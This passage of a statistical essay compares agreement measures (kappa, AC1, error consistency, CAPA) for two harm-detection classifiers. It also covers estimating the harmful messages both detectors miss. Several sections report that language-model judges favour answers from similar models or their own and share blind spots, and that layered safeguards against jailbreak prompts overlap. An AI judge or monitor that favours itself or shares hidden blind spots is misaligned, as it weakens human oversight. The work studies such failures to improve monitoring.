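| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.89 | 0.14 | 19.5% |

The last column shows a reason for the low kappa, even though it seems unfair to rate the same two people so differently because they were given different items. At a prevalence of 1%, about 84% of each rater's flags are false alarms, and the other rater confirms fewer than one flag in five. Someone who has to act on a flag is much worse off than at a prevalence of 50%, although the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

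Krippendorff, whose alpha behaves much like kappa when flags are rare, holds that labels with little variation provide little evidence of reliability. Two smoke alarms that stay silent for a year in a house without a fire agree every day, but they would also agree if their batteries were dead. A low or undefined coefficient in that case means that we can't tell from the year's record whether the alarms work, not that they are faulty.

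*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) compares the two coefficients. According to Menzner and Leidner, Vach and Gerke stress that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model rather than repairing an estimate of the same quantity. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns that the labels many researchers use to describe kappa don't carry over to AC1. Those labels come from Landis and Koch, who called values above 0.80 "almost perfect".

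The two sides want to measure different things. Gwet wants a measure of the raters that shouldn't depend on which items they see. Krippendorff wants to know whether a particular set of labels can be trusted to tell items apart. Both aims are reasonable, and agreement not to flag an item can be worth counting. In Menzner and Leidner's example, aircraft engineers tick possible defects on a checklist. Almost every box should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty have agreed on something important, provided both looked for the defect.

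AC1 can't tell whether they looked. This is easy to check by giving it a detector that doesn't.

### The null-detector test

A coefficient meant to measure shared judgement should fall when the null detector replaces B. The first row below covers two detectors that flag at random at the same rates as A and B.

| Pair | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two random detectors | 0 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
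| A and B | 0.047 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| A and the null detector | 0 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

Replacing B with the null detector, which never flags anything, lowers kappa to zero but raises PABAK and AC1. AC1 is also almost the same for A and B (0.9893) as for the random pair (0.9887). Two null detectors would get a perfect 1 on both PABAK and AC1.

With flag rates this low, AC1 can range only from 0.9887, if A and B never flag the same message, to 0.9994, if their flags overlap as much as possible. Kappa ranges from −0.01 to 0.95 between the same extremes. AC1's narrow range also qualifies one argument in its favour, that it varies less from sample to sample. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who found this and recommended AC1 for small samples with skewed verdicts. A coefficient with so narrow a range will vary little between samples, but this is of little use if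 its value hardly depends on whether the flags coincide.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different coefficient, Bangdiwala's B-statistic. It divides the sum of the two squared agreement counts, *a*² + *d*², by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. They consider it an advantage that the B-statistic stays close to raw agreement when nearly all items fall in one agreement cell. For the same reason, it fails the test, rising from 0.989 for A and B to 0.994 for A and the null detector.

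These coefficients all depend on prevalence too. Here are their values when A and B keep their error rates and only the mix of messages changes.

| Prevalence | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

AC1 falls by more than half between live traffic and a balanced test set, and PABAK falls by two thirds. Gwet's proof that raw agreement doesn't depend on prevalence holds only if each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, so it doesn't apply to A and B, which are much more accurate on harmless messages. As harmful messages become more common, kappa first rises because false alarms make up a smaller share of the flags, then falls because the flag rates of A and B diverge.

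#### Null raters in medical studies

The test is less artificial than it may seem, because raters who never use the rare verdict also appear in the studies that recommend AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, compared diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients at a Thai hospital. In one pair of raters who saw ten patients, one rater diagnosed dependent personality disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in none. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.890.

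The same thing happened with two other disorders for that pair and with one disorder for another pair. In all four cases, Wongpakaran and colleagues prefer AC1 because it is closer to the percentage of agreement. But the only diagnosis either rater made was one that the other didn't confirm. A single unconfirmed diagnosis is too little evidence to call the raters unreliable, and it is certainly no evidence that they can recognise the disorder. (They also apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, which moves one pair from "moderate" to "substantial".)

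Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, go further and suggest that AC1 might always be the right choice. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The first evaluator answered "community" for four trials, the second for none and the third for six. For this question, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

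The published agreement of 0.842 fits 48 trials on which all three evaluators agreed, leaving nine that at least one evaluator classified as "community". The first and third evaluators gave that answer ten times between them, so they must have both given it on exactly one trial. These counts also reproduce the published AC1 almost exactly. A reader looking for community trials would have nine candidates, only one of them chosen by two evaluators, and could not tell this from an AC1 of 0.88.

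On another question, about trial design, kappa was 0.230 and AC1 was 0.781. Zec and colleagues consider the AC1 value plausible because it is in line with the raw agreement, but they also say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

### The limit of kappa

Radiologists face an extreme version of the same problem. They report the abnormalities they find but don't list every healthy part of the body, so the number of places that two radiologists both consider healthy is unknown. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, examined what happens to kappa as that number grows without limit.

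With *N* for the total number of items, kappa can be written as

κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*b* + *c*)*N* + 2(*ad* − *bc*)].

Dividing the top and bottom by *d*, the number of items that both detectors pass, gives

κ = 2(*a* − *bc*/*d*) / [(*b* + *c*)*N*/*d* + 2(*a* − *bc*/*d*)].

Now let *d* grow while *a*, *b* and *c* stay the same. The term *bc*/*d* shrinks to zero. *N* is *d* plus a fixed number, so *N*/*d* approaches 1. What remains is

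κ → 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

which is positive agreement. Carpentier and colleagues also show that kappa's derivative with respect to *d* is positive, so kappa climbs towards this limit from below and never passes it.

They applied the result to full-body scans of 84 children, which two radiologists had read independently. Both radiologists reported the same 173 lesions, the first reported another 57, and the second another 19. Kappa depends on how many possible lesion sites one assumes each child has.

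| Assumed sites per child | Places that both radiologists passed | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the reported lesions | 0 | −0.129 |
| 17, the most lesions found in one child | 1,179 | 0.789 |
| 95, the number of distinct sites in the sample | 7,731 | 0.815 |
| No limit | infinite | 0.820 |

After the first few thousand shared passes, further ones make almost no difference to kappa, and the unit of comparison matters more. When Carpentier and colleagues compared two radiologists by child instead of by lesion, counting them as agreeing if each had found any lesion in the child, kappa rose to 0.919. An operator who compares detectors by conversation instead of by message may get a similar increase, since two detectors can flag different messages in the same conversation.

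For A and B, kappa is 0.047 and the limit is 0.053. If the detectors passed ten times as many messages without flagging any more, kappa would be 0.052.

This result explains much of the first paradox. Kappa is low in live traffic because the two detectors seldom share false alarms. Shared passes aren't the cause, since adding more of them raises kappa slightly. When flags are rare, a kappa of 0.05 means that about one flag in 20 is shared with the other detector. That figure describes the verdicts accurately and needs no adjustment.

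PABAK and AC1 have a limitation too, because both approach 1 as *d* grows, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are, even if *a* is zero. The threat detector and the drug detector each flag 1% of messages and never flag the same one, yet their AC1 is 0.98.

The limit also shows that for rare flags the choice between kappa and positive agreement is mostly a matter of taste. Carpentier and colleagues treat the formula as a form of kappa, while Hripcsak and Rothschild proposed it under the name F1 as a replacement for kappa in medicine, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical review of agreement statistics. The review objects that F1 should be about 0.5 when raters neither agree nor disagree, and rescales it to 2 × F1 − 1 to make this neutral point zero. But unrelated detectors have an F1 of 0.5 only if they flag half of the items. If each flags 0.5%, the neutral value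 is 0.005. The rescaled figure for A and B would be −0.89, which suggests that they contradict each other, even though they share nearly ten times as many flags as expected by chance.

### High AC1 in current studies

Researchers who evaluate language models now face this choice often, because their judges pass most of the outputs they check. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested how three language models report the positions of political parties, using material from the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. A panel of three smaller models judged the answers. Five of the questions the panel considered concerned impartiality, such as whether an answer praised the party's stance or softened its rhetoric.

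The three judges gave a passing verdict on impartiality 96.6% of the time, and all three agreed in 93.0% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Scott's pi for several raters, was 0.292, while AC1 was 0.950. Peters and colleagues report both but prefer AC1 because, they argue, high pass rates make kappa underestimate agreement.

The published figures imply that when one judge failed an answer to one of these questions, another judge also failed it only about 31% of the time. The judges split in 7.0% of cases, and there were too few failing verdicts for all three to have failed the same answer in more than about 1.1%. Splits were therefore at least six times as common as unanimous failures. AC1 is reasonable support for the claim that the models were usually impartial, but poor support for any particular failing verdict, for which kappa is the better guide.

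Most of the failures probably came from one question, whether the answer toned down the party's language. Of the impartiality questions, the judges agreed least on this one, with an AC1 of 0.79 and unanimity in 76% of cases. These rounded figures imply that judges gave a failing verdict roughly 14% of the time and that kappa was around 0.3. One of the study's main findings, the toning-down of political language, rests on this question, although taking the majority vote of three judges should remove some of the noise.

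*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports that language models generally agree on which research papers to include in literature reviews, based on a mean AC1 of 0.830. Models that each included a random 8% of papers would get the same value. The real models surely agreed more than random selection would produce, but AC1 alone doesn't show it.

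### Kappas near zero among four classifiers

A low kappa can also mislead researchers who take it as proof that detectors disagree about what is harmful. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran five language models on four safety benchmarks. Each benchmark comes with its own classifier, and they applied all four to every response.

| Classifier | Benchmark | What the benchmark measures |
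|---|---|---|
| Longformer | DoNotAnswer | Whether the model refuses a harmful instruction |
| Llama-2-13B-cls | HarmBench | Whether an attempt to elicit harmful behaviour succeeds |
| Perspective API | RealToxicityPrompts | Whether the text is toxic |
| ToxiGenRoBERTa | ToxiGen | Whether the text contains implicit hate speech |

Gugg and colleagues calculated kappa for each of the six pairs of classifiers on each of the four benchmarks. Most of the 24 values were below 0.05, and the highest was 0.384. They conclude that the classifiers show minimal overall consensus, which they say highlights how subjective automated safety evaluation is.

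The detectors' different targets explain a good part of the low kappas. A polite, accurate set of instructions for making a weapon is a successful attack but contains no toxic language, so Llama-2-13B-cls would be correct to flag it and Perspective would be correct to pass it. The kappas fit this explanation, since the two highest were for pairs with related targets (0.384 for Longformer and Llama-2-13B-cls on HarmBench, and 0.331 for Perspective and ToxiGenRoBERTa on RealToxicityPrompts). Gugg and colleagues suggest shared training data or similar architectures as the likely reason for the higher agreement, but similar tasks would be enough to explain it.

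Unequal flag rates probably explain some of the rest. In the baseline runs, Llama-2-13B-cls flagged an average of 36% of the HarmBench responses as successful attacks. Gugg and colleagues don't report how many of the same responses Perspective flagged. If it flagged 1%, the highest possible kappa for the pair would be 0.035, even if Llama-2-13B-cls flagged every one of them. The reported kappa of 0.006 would still mean a small overlap, but it is much less extreme compared with a maximum of 0.035 than with a maximum of 1. The two-by-two tables would show how much of each low value is due to this limit.

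Perspective and ToxiGenRoBERTa are the pair that best supports Gugg and colleagues. Both look for offensive language, and both flagged few responses on their own benchmarks, at most 6% for any model in the baseline runs. If both also flagged few responses, and at similar rates, when run on the same responses, then kappa is roughly the share of one classifier's flags that the other also raised. That share would be about a third on RealToxicityPrompts and only about a tenth on the other three benchmarks. These two classifiers therefore do seem to disagree about much the same question.

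Gugg and colleagues don't regard even a kappa of 0.331 as a robust consensus. If both classifiers flagged 2% of those responses, verdicts with that kappa would have an AC1 of 0.97. Peters and colleagues reported a slightly lower kappa, 0.292, alongside an AC1 of 0.950, and described their judges as consistent.

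## Whether two detectors miss the same harmful items

Running B on every message that A passes helps only with the harmful messages that A misses and B catches. Harmful messages that both detectors pass, called *joint misses*, still get through. Agreement coefficients can't show how many there are, because the two-by-two table counts them in the same cell as the harmless messages that both detectors rightly pass. In the example pair, that cell contains 70 joint misses and 989,035 harmless messages.

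### The range of joint misses

Of the 1,000 harmful messages, A catches 900 and B catches 300. If A catches everything that B catches, the 100 messages that A misses are all joint misses. If the 300 that B catches include those 100, there are no joint misses. If the detectors' errors are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 70.

| | Both catch | Only A catches | Only B catches | Both miss | Raw agreement |
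|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **B catches all that A misses** | 200 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 98.93% |
| **Independent errors** | 270 | 630 | 30 | 70 | 98.94% |
| **A catches all that B catches** | 300 | 600 | 0 | 100 | 98.95% |

Raw agreement changes by only 0.02 percentage points between the best case and the worst. A rise in B's false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.52% would change it by as much. Raw agreement is also highest when B catches nothing that A misses, because two detectors that miss the same message agree about it.

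Adding B as a second layer produces 4,970 more false alarms in all three cases. It also catches 100 more harmful items if B's catches overlap with A's as little as possible, 30 more if the detectors' errors are independent, and none if B's catches overlap fully with A's. That is about 50 false alarms per extra catch in the best case and 166 if errors are independent. An operator who uses B to confirm A's flags would prefer full overlap, because B then confirms 300 of A's catches rather than the 200 it confirms when overlap is smallest.

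False alarms can overlap too, which would make a second layer cheaper. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several defences against prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards. At least one defence refused 60% of a set of benign prompts. The figure would have been 81% if the defences had refused independently, and 39% if their refusals had overlapped completely. A defence that differs from the others is therefore the expensive kind to add. (When the study ran the defences together as one stack, the saving from overlap disappeared.)

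Researchers can count joint misses directly if they insert the harmful items themselves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based checker detected 71% of the faults, and a majority vote of language-model judges detected 87%. Given those rates, the two methods could have jointly missed anywhere from zero to 13% of the faults. Together they detected 97%, so both missed about 3%, close to the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

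The benchmark's own grader detected 91% of the faults, more than either of the other two methods, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. It also missed skipped checks in unmodified runs. Of 587 such runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this. Together, the three methods detected every planted fault, which is encouraging but covers only the kinds of fault that the researchers thought to plant.

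### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed *error consistency*, a measure of whether two decision makers go wrong on the same items. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures as people do. They marked each answer right or wrong and calculated Cohen's kappa on the marks instead of on the answers. If two decision makers are independent, their accuracies determine how often they would be right together or wrong together, just as flag rates determine expected agreement. Error consistency is 0 at that level and 1 if the errors coincide perfectly.

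The networks were more consistent with each other in which images they got wrong than people were. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the experiments, one with line drawings and one with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two systems with similar accuracy can therefore fail on quite different items, which is what an operator hopes for when adding a second detector.

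Calculating error consistency on all traffic doesn't work for detectors. A detector has only two possible verdicts, so two detectors are both right or both wrong whenever they give the same verdict. The observed share of items on which this happens is therefore their raw agreement, which is 98.94% for A and B. Their accuracies of 99.49% and 99.43% give an expected share of 98.93% and an error consistency of 0.012. Error consistency would rise only from −0.001 with no joint misses to 0.018 with 100, because false alarms account for 9,990 of the 10,790 errors that A and B make between them.

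*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares a conventional machine-learning model with a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, at finding money laundering. Among the illicit transactions it selected, the language model alone caught 410 and the conventional model alone caught 59. Including the harmless transactions hides this difference, because the language model wrongly flagged 2,064 that the conventional model got right. Across all the selected transactions, only the conventional model was right 2,123 times, and only the language model was right 433 times.

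Calculating error consistency on harmful items only fixes this. A detector is right about a harmful message when it flags the message, so error consistency on these items is Cohen's kappa for the two detectors' verdicts. If their errors are independent, A and B are expected to agree on 34% of harmful messages, and error consistency is 0. It is −0.21 if B catches everything that A misses, and 0.09 if A catches everything that B catches.

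### Unequal accuracy and small samples

Unequal sensitivities limit error consistency in the same way that unequal flag rates limit kappa. If two detectors have sensitivities of 90% and 30%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.09. At that maximum, the second detector catches no harmful items that the first misses, even though 0.09 looks negligible.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a way to interpret such values. Suppose one classifier copies another's result on some share of the items and otherwise responds independently. If the two have equal accuracy, error consistency is simply the share copied. If their accuracies differ, it is the share copied multiplied by a mismatch factor, which for right-or-wrong marks works out as

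2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂),

where *p*₁ is the accuracy of the classifier that the other copies and *p*₂ is the accuracy of the one that copies.

For A and B, the factor is 0.27. When A catches everything that B catches, B behaves as if it copied A's verdict on a third of the harmful messages and let the rest through. A third of 0.27 is 0.09. The data also fit A copying B's verdict on one in seven harmful messages and flagging the rest, so the share copied depends on which detector we treat as the copier.

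Klein and colleagues also prove that error consistency is zero if one classifier is always right, however accurate the other is, and they note that the same is true if one is always wrong. The null detector is always wrong about harmful messages, so its error consistency with A on those messages is zero, even though it shares all 100 of A's misses, the largest number possible. B also gets zero when its errors are independent of A's, but it catches 30 of the 100 messages A misses. An operator should therefore check the number of joint misses as well as the coefficient.

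The coefficient is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the noise with a bootstrap: they repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and recalculate error consistency. The middle 95% of the values form the confidence interval. In their simulations with 400 items, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the difference earlier research had found between people and machines. When they applied the method to that research, people were still more consistent with one another than with the networks. The ranking of the 52 networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

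They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, no higher than 90%. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a recent application by Athreya and Malladi (2026), used 80 silhouettes to compare 45 vision models with people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the human observers, only four were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The general gap in consistency is probably real, but 80 images is a small sample for ranking individual models.

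Measuring joint misses would require all 1,000 items to be harmful, and the example's million messages contain only 1,000 harmful ones. In a smaller test with 100 harmful messages, B would catch about three that A missed if the detectors' errors were independent. In about one such test in 20, B would catch none that A missed, and an operator could wrongly conclude that B adds nothing.

### CAPA and the similarity of language models

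Error consistency has another weakness when there are more than two possible answers. Two models that are always wrong but never choose the same answer get a perfect score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, not only its top choice.

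For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the average over all questions. Expected agreement is

*p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1),

where *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. CAPA then puts both figures into the same formula as kappa.

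The probabilities matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, so error consistency counts one model as right and the other as wrong, but CAPA's observed agreement is 0.50. If the first model instead gives 99% and 1%, and the second still gives 51% and 49%, their top choices match, although the first is sure and the second is nearly undecided. CAPA's observed agreement is then 0.51, almost the same as before.

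With two options, the last factor in CAPA's expected agreement is 1. If only the verdicts are available, each model's chosen option gets a probability of 1, and Goel and colleagues show that CAPA is then identical to error consistency. CAPA therefore adds nothing to error consistency for detectors that return only flag or pass, and it has the same problem with false alarms on live traffic.

The full version of CAPA could work on harmful items if the detectors return scores that are real probabilities. But it doesn't account for the threshold at which a detector flags a message. If two identical detectors give every harmful message a score of 0.6, observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is zero, even though both detectors would miss every harmful message at a threshold of 0.7.

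#### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study language-model judges. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The same models had also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, so the researchers knew how accurate each model was. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

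Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles good models and should give them higher marks. Controlling for accuracy left a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

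*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language-model judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have chosen the same answer. In the paper's tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Similarly, if an operator uses a language-model judge to look for harm that a detector missed, the judge will report too few misses if it tends to miss the same kinds of harm.

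Later research has found a narrower form of favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The quality of the answers didn't explain the difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cautions that a simple comparison can confuse favouritism with a real difference in quality, so it is necessary to account for quality.

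### Shared mistakes and difficult questions

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, grouping them by accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

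If two detectors are both wrong about a message, they must have given the same flag-or-pass verdict. Their rate of agreement on messages they both get wrong is therefore always 100%, which makes it useless for comparing pairs of detectors. How often both are wrong can vary from pair to pair.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges both studies' conclusions. If some questions are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, the models will be right and wrong together even if nothing else connects them. The earlier studies compared the models with a baseline that ignored this. Jo and colleagues reanalysed two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it changed from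 strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the estimate of difficulty comes from the same models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, since the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of shared errors as independent. They conclude that researchers must decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and check whether their results hold under other reasonable choices.

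Suppose half of the example pair's 1,000 harmful messages are blatant and half are subtle. A catches all 500 blatant messages and 400 subtle ones, while B catches 250 and 50. If their errors are independent within each group, both miss 20% × 90% of the subtle messages, or 90, compared with the 70 expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000. Error consistency is therefore 0.06 across all harmful messages but 0 within each group. Adjusting for difficulty helps a researcher explain why the detectors fail together, but an operator who wants to know how many harmful messages both miss needs the unadjusted count of 90.

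*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks to find a way to predict which models fail together. Its measure is the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases where at least one is wrong. Unlike CAPA, it leaves out cases where both models are right. When there are only two possible verdicts and every message is harmful, this measure is Gilbert's tornado ratio applied to misses. For A and B, it is 70 / 730, or 9.6%.

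After a correction for chance, the models still shared more wrong answers than expected. The correction allows for wrong answers that most models tend to choose, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about difficulty. Models shared more failures when a file-compression program could better exploit patterns common to their answers to open-ended prompts. Similarity in the meaning of those answers didn't predict shared failures. The corrected score was 0.167 for the pairs most alike on the compression measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Choosing a second detector that merely words its explanations differently may therefore achieve little, although nobody has shown that the compression measure works for safety verdicts.

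Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that the number of language-model judges on a jury matters less than how closely their errors are related.

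Yet at least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the legal questions. A person taking legal advice can't use this because they can't tell which model is right. A safety service can partly use it by flagging a message whenever any detector does, though this usually causes more false alarms.

### Estimating the harm that nobody caught

Statisticians can use the flags alone to estimate how many harmful items both detectors missed. The simplest method is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

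*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same method for two factory inspectors. The method requires counts of the defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. For detectors, people must first check the flags and remove the false alarms. In the example, they would have to read 10,895 flagged messages, which is a lot but far fewer than a million.

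If errors are independent, these checks confirm 900 catches by A and 300 by B, including 270 by both. A caught 270 of B's 300, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all harmful messages, its 900 catches imply a total of 1,000:

estimated total = 900 × 300 / 270 = 1,000.

The detectors found 930 different harmful messages between them, so the estimate leaves 70 joint misses, which is correct. (With unchecked flags the same formula gives 5,895 × 5,295 / 295, or about 106,000 harmful messages, because most of the flags are false.)

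The estimate depends entirely on the two detectors catching harmful items independently. If A catches everything B catches, A seems to have caught 100% of the harm, and the estimated total is 900 × 300 / 300 = 900, which leaves out the 100 harmful items both detectors missed. The table includes the case with blatant and subtle messages.

| | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated joint misses | Actual joint misses |
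|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **B catches all that A misses** | 1,000 | 1,350 | 350 | 0 |
| **Independent errors** | 930 | 1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| **Both weaker on subtle messages** | 910 | 931 | 21 | 90 |
| **A catches all that B catches** | 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The estimate falls as the true number of joint misses rises, so detectors with the same blind spots produce the most reassuring result. The case with subtle messages is probably the most realistic of the four, and in that case the method finds fewer than a quarter of the joint misses.

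*Latent-class models* go further and don't require anyone to check the flags. They treat the truth about each item as an unobserved, or latent, variable and estimate it together with the detectors' error rates. Hui and Walter introduced this approach in 1980 for medical tests without a reliable reference test. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the formula for the share of animals that test positive on both tests. In terms of detectors it is

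share both flag = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × prevalence + false positive rate₁ × false positive rate₂ × (1 − prevalence).

The other three cells of the two-by-two table have similar formulas. Since the four shares add up to 100%, one table provides three independent figures, but there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two false positive rates and the prevalence. A second population adds three more figures and only one more unknown, its own prevalence, so there are then enough figures to solve for all six unknowns.

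An operator could use ordinary traffic as one population and messages from accounts reported by users as the other. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, another study of animal tests, lists three conditions: prevalence must differ between the populations, the tests must perform equally well in both, and the tests' errors must be independent among items with the same true status. Equal performance is doubtful for reported accounts, since people may mostly report blatant messages, which are easier to catch.

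Independence is often doubtful too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or may all be less sensitive in mild cases. Similarly, two guard models may have learned from the same training data, and both may miss polite threats more often than crude ones.

The effect is the same as in capture-recapture. Suppose A catches every harmful message that B catches, and that 0.1% of messages are harmful in one stream and 10% in another. A latent-class model that assumes independence would estimate A's sensitivity at about 100% instead of 90%, and B's at 33% instead of 30%. It would estimate prevalence at about 0.09% and 9%, because it would in effect count the harmful messages that both detectors missed as harmless.

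Some latent-class models allow for dependence between tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* tested such models on simulated data and recommends allowing for dependence among infected patients even if researchers only suspect it. In the simulations, wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. This is a fair reason to use the method for estimating error rates in general, but it is less reassuring about harmful messages that both detectors miss. The detectors can produce the same flags whether or not such messages exist, and people can tell the difference only by labelling some of the passed messages.

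## How to sample and report a comparison

You can calculate positive agreement from the detectors' verdicts alone, which are easy to collect. To calculate sensitivity, you also need labels, and a person has to read each message to label it. When flags and harm are both rare, a simple random sample of ordinary size contains too few flags to measure positive agreement and almost no harmful messages to measure sensitivity.

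### How few flags a random sample contains

Suppose two detectors each flag 1% of messages, and a researcher runs both on 1,000 random messages. Each flags about ten. If both flag four of the same messages, each flags another six alone and both pass the remaining 984. Positive agreement is 8/20, or 40%.

Of the 16 messages that at least one detector flagged, both flagged 4, so the Jaccard coefficient (*J*) is 25%. The score interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 50%. Converting both ends into positive agreement with 2*J* / (1 + *J*) gives 18% to 66%, so the detectors might share most of their flags or fewer than one in five.

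Raw agreement in the same sample is 98.8%, with an interval of 97.9% to 99.3%. Two detectors that each flag 1% of messages must agree on at least 98% of them, so even this narrow interval is weak evidence that they flag the same messages.

The interval also depends on the formula. Vanbelle and colleagues use the delta method, which estimates a standard error and extends the interval about two standard errors on each side. Here it gives 13% to 67%. They warn that it works poorly with two observers and fewer than 30 patients. This sample has 1,000 messages, but only 16 of them affect positive agreement. For agreement levels close to 1, they suggest alternatives such as the bootstrap, but the bootstrap fails when agreement is close to 0. If A and B from the example pair screen 1,000 random messages, about three samples in four will contain no message that both flag. Every resample then also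 contains none, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. With 11 flagged messages and no overlap, the score formula gives a more realistic 0% to 41%.

Vanbelle and colleagues calculate that six obstetricians would need to read only 111 heart-rate traces to measure a raw agreement of 80% with an interval ten percentage points wide, if 35% of traces were abnormal. Measuring a positive agreement of 40% with an equally narrow interval takes about 30,000 messages for the two detectors that flag 1% of messages, which requires computing time but no labels. The interval for positive agreement on the example pair's million messages is 4.7% to 5.9%.

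These formulas assume that the messages are independent. If one spammer sends the same text 500 times, the 500 verdicts are closer to a single observation, so the interval is too narrow. Resampling whole users instead of single messages accounts for this dependence.

### Sampling by cell

Labeling is harder because a random sample of 1,000 of the example pair's messages would contain one harmful message on average. But harm is much more common in some cells of the two-by-two table than in others, so the operator can use the detectors' verdicts to choose which messages to label. Most of the 295 messages that both detectors flag are harmful, but only 70 of the 989,105 that both pass are.

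An operator can therefore draw a separate random sample from each cell. The following is a typical result for 200 labels from each of the first three cells.

| Cell | Messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Messages per label | Estimated harmful | Actually harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Both flag** | 295 | 200 | 183 | 1.475 | 270 | 270 |
| **Only A flags** | 5,600 | 200 | 22 | 28 | 616 | 630 |
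| **Only B flags** | 5,000 | 200 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

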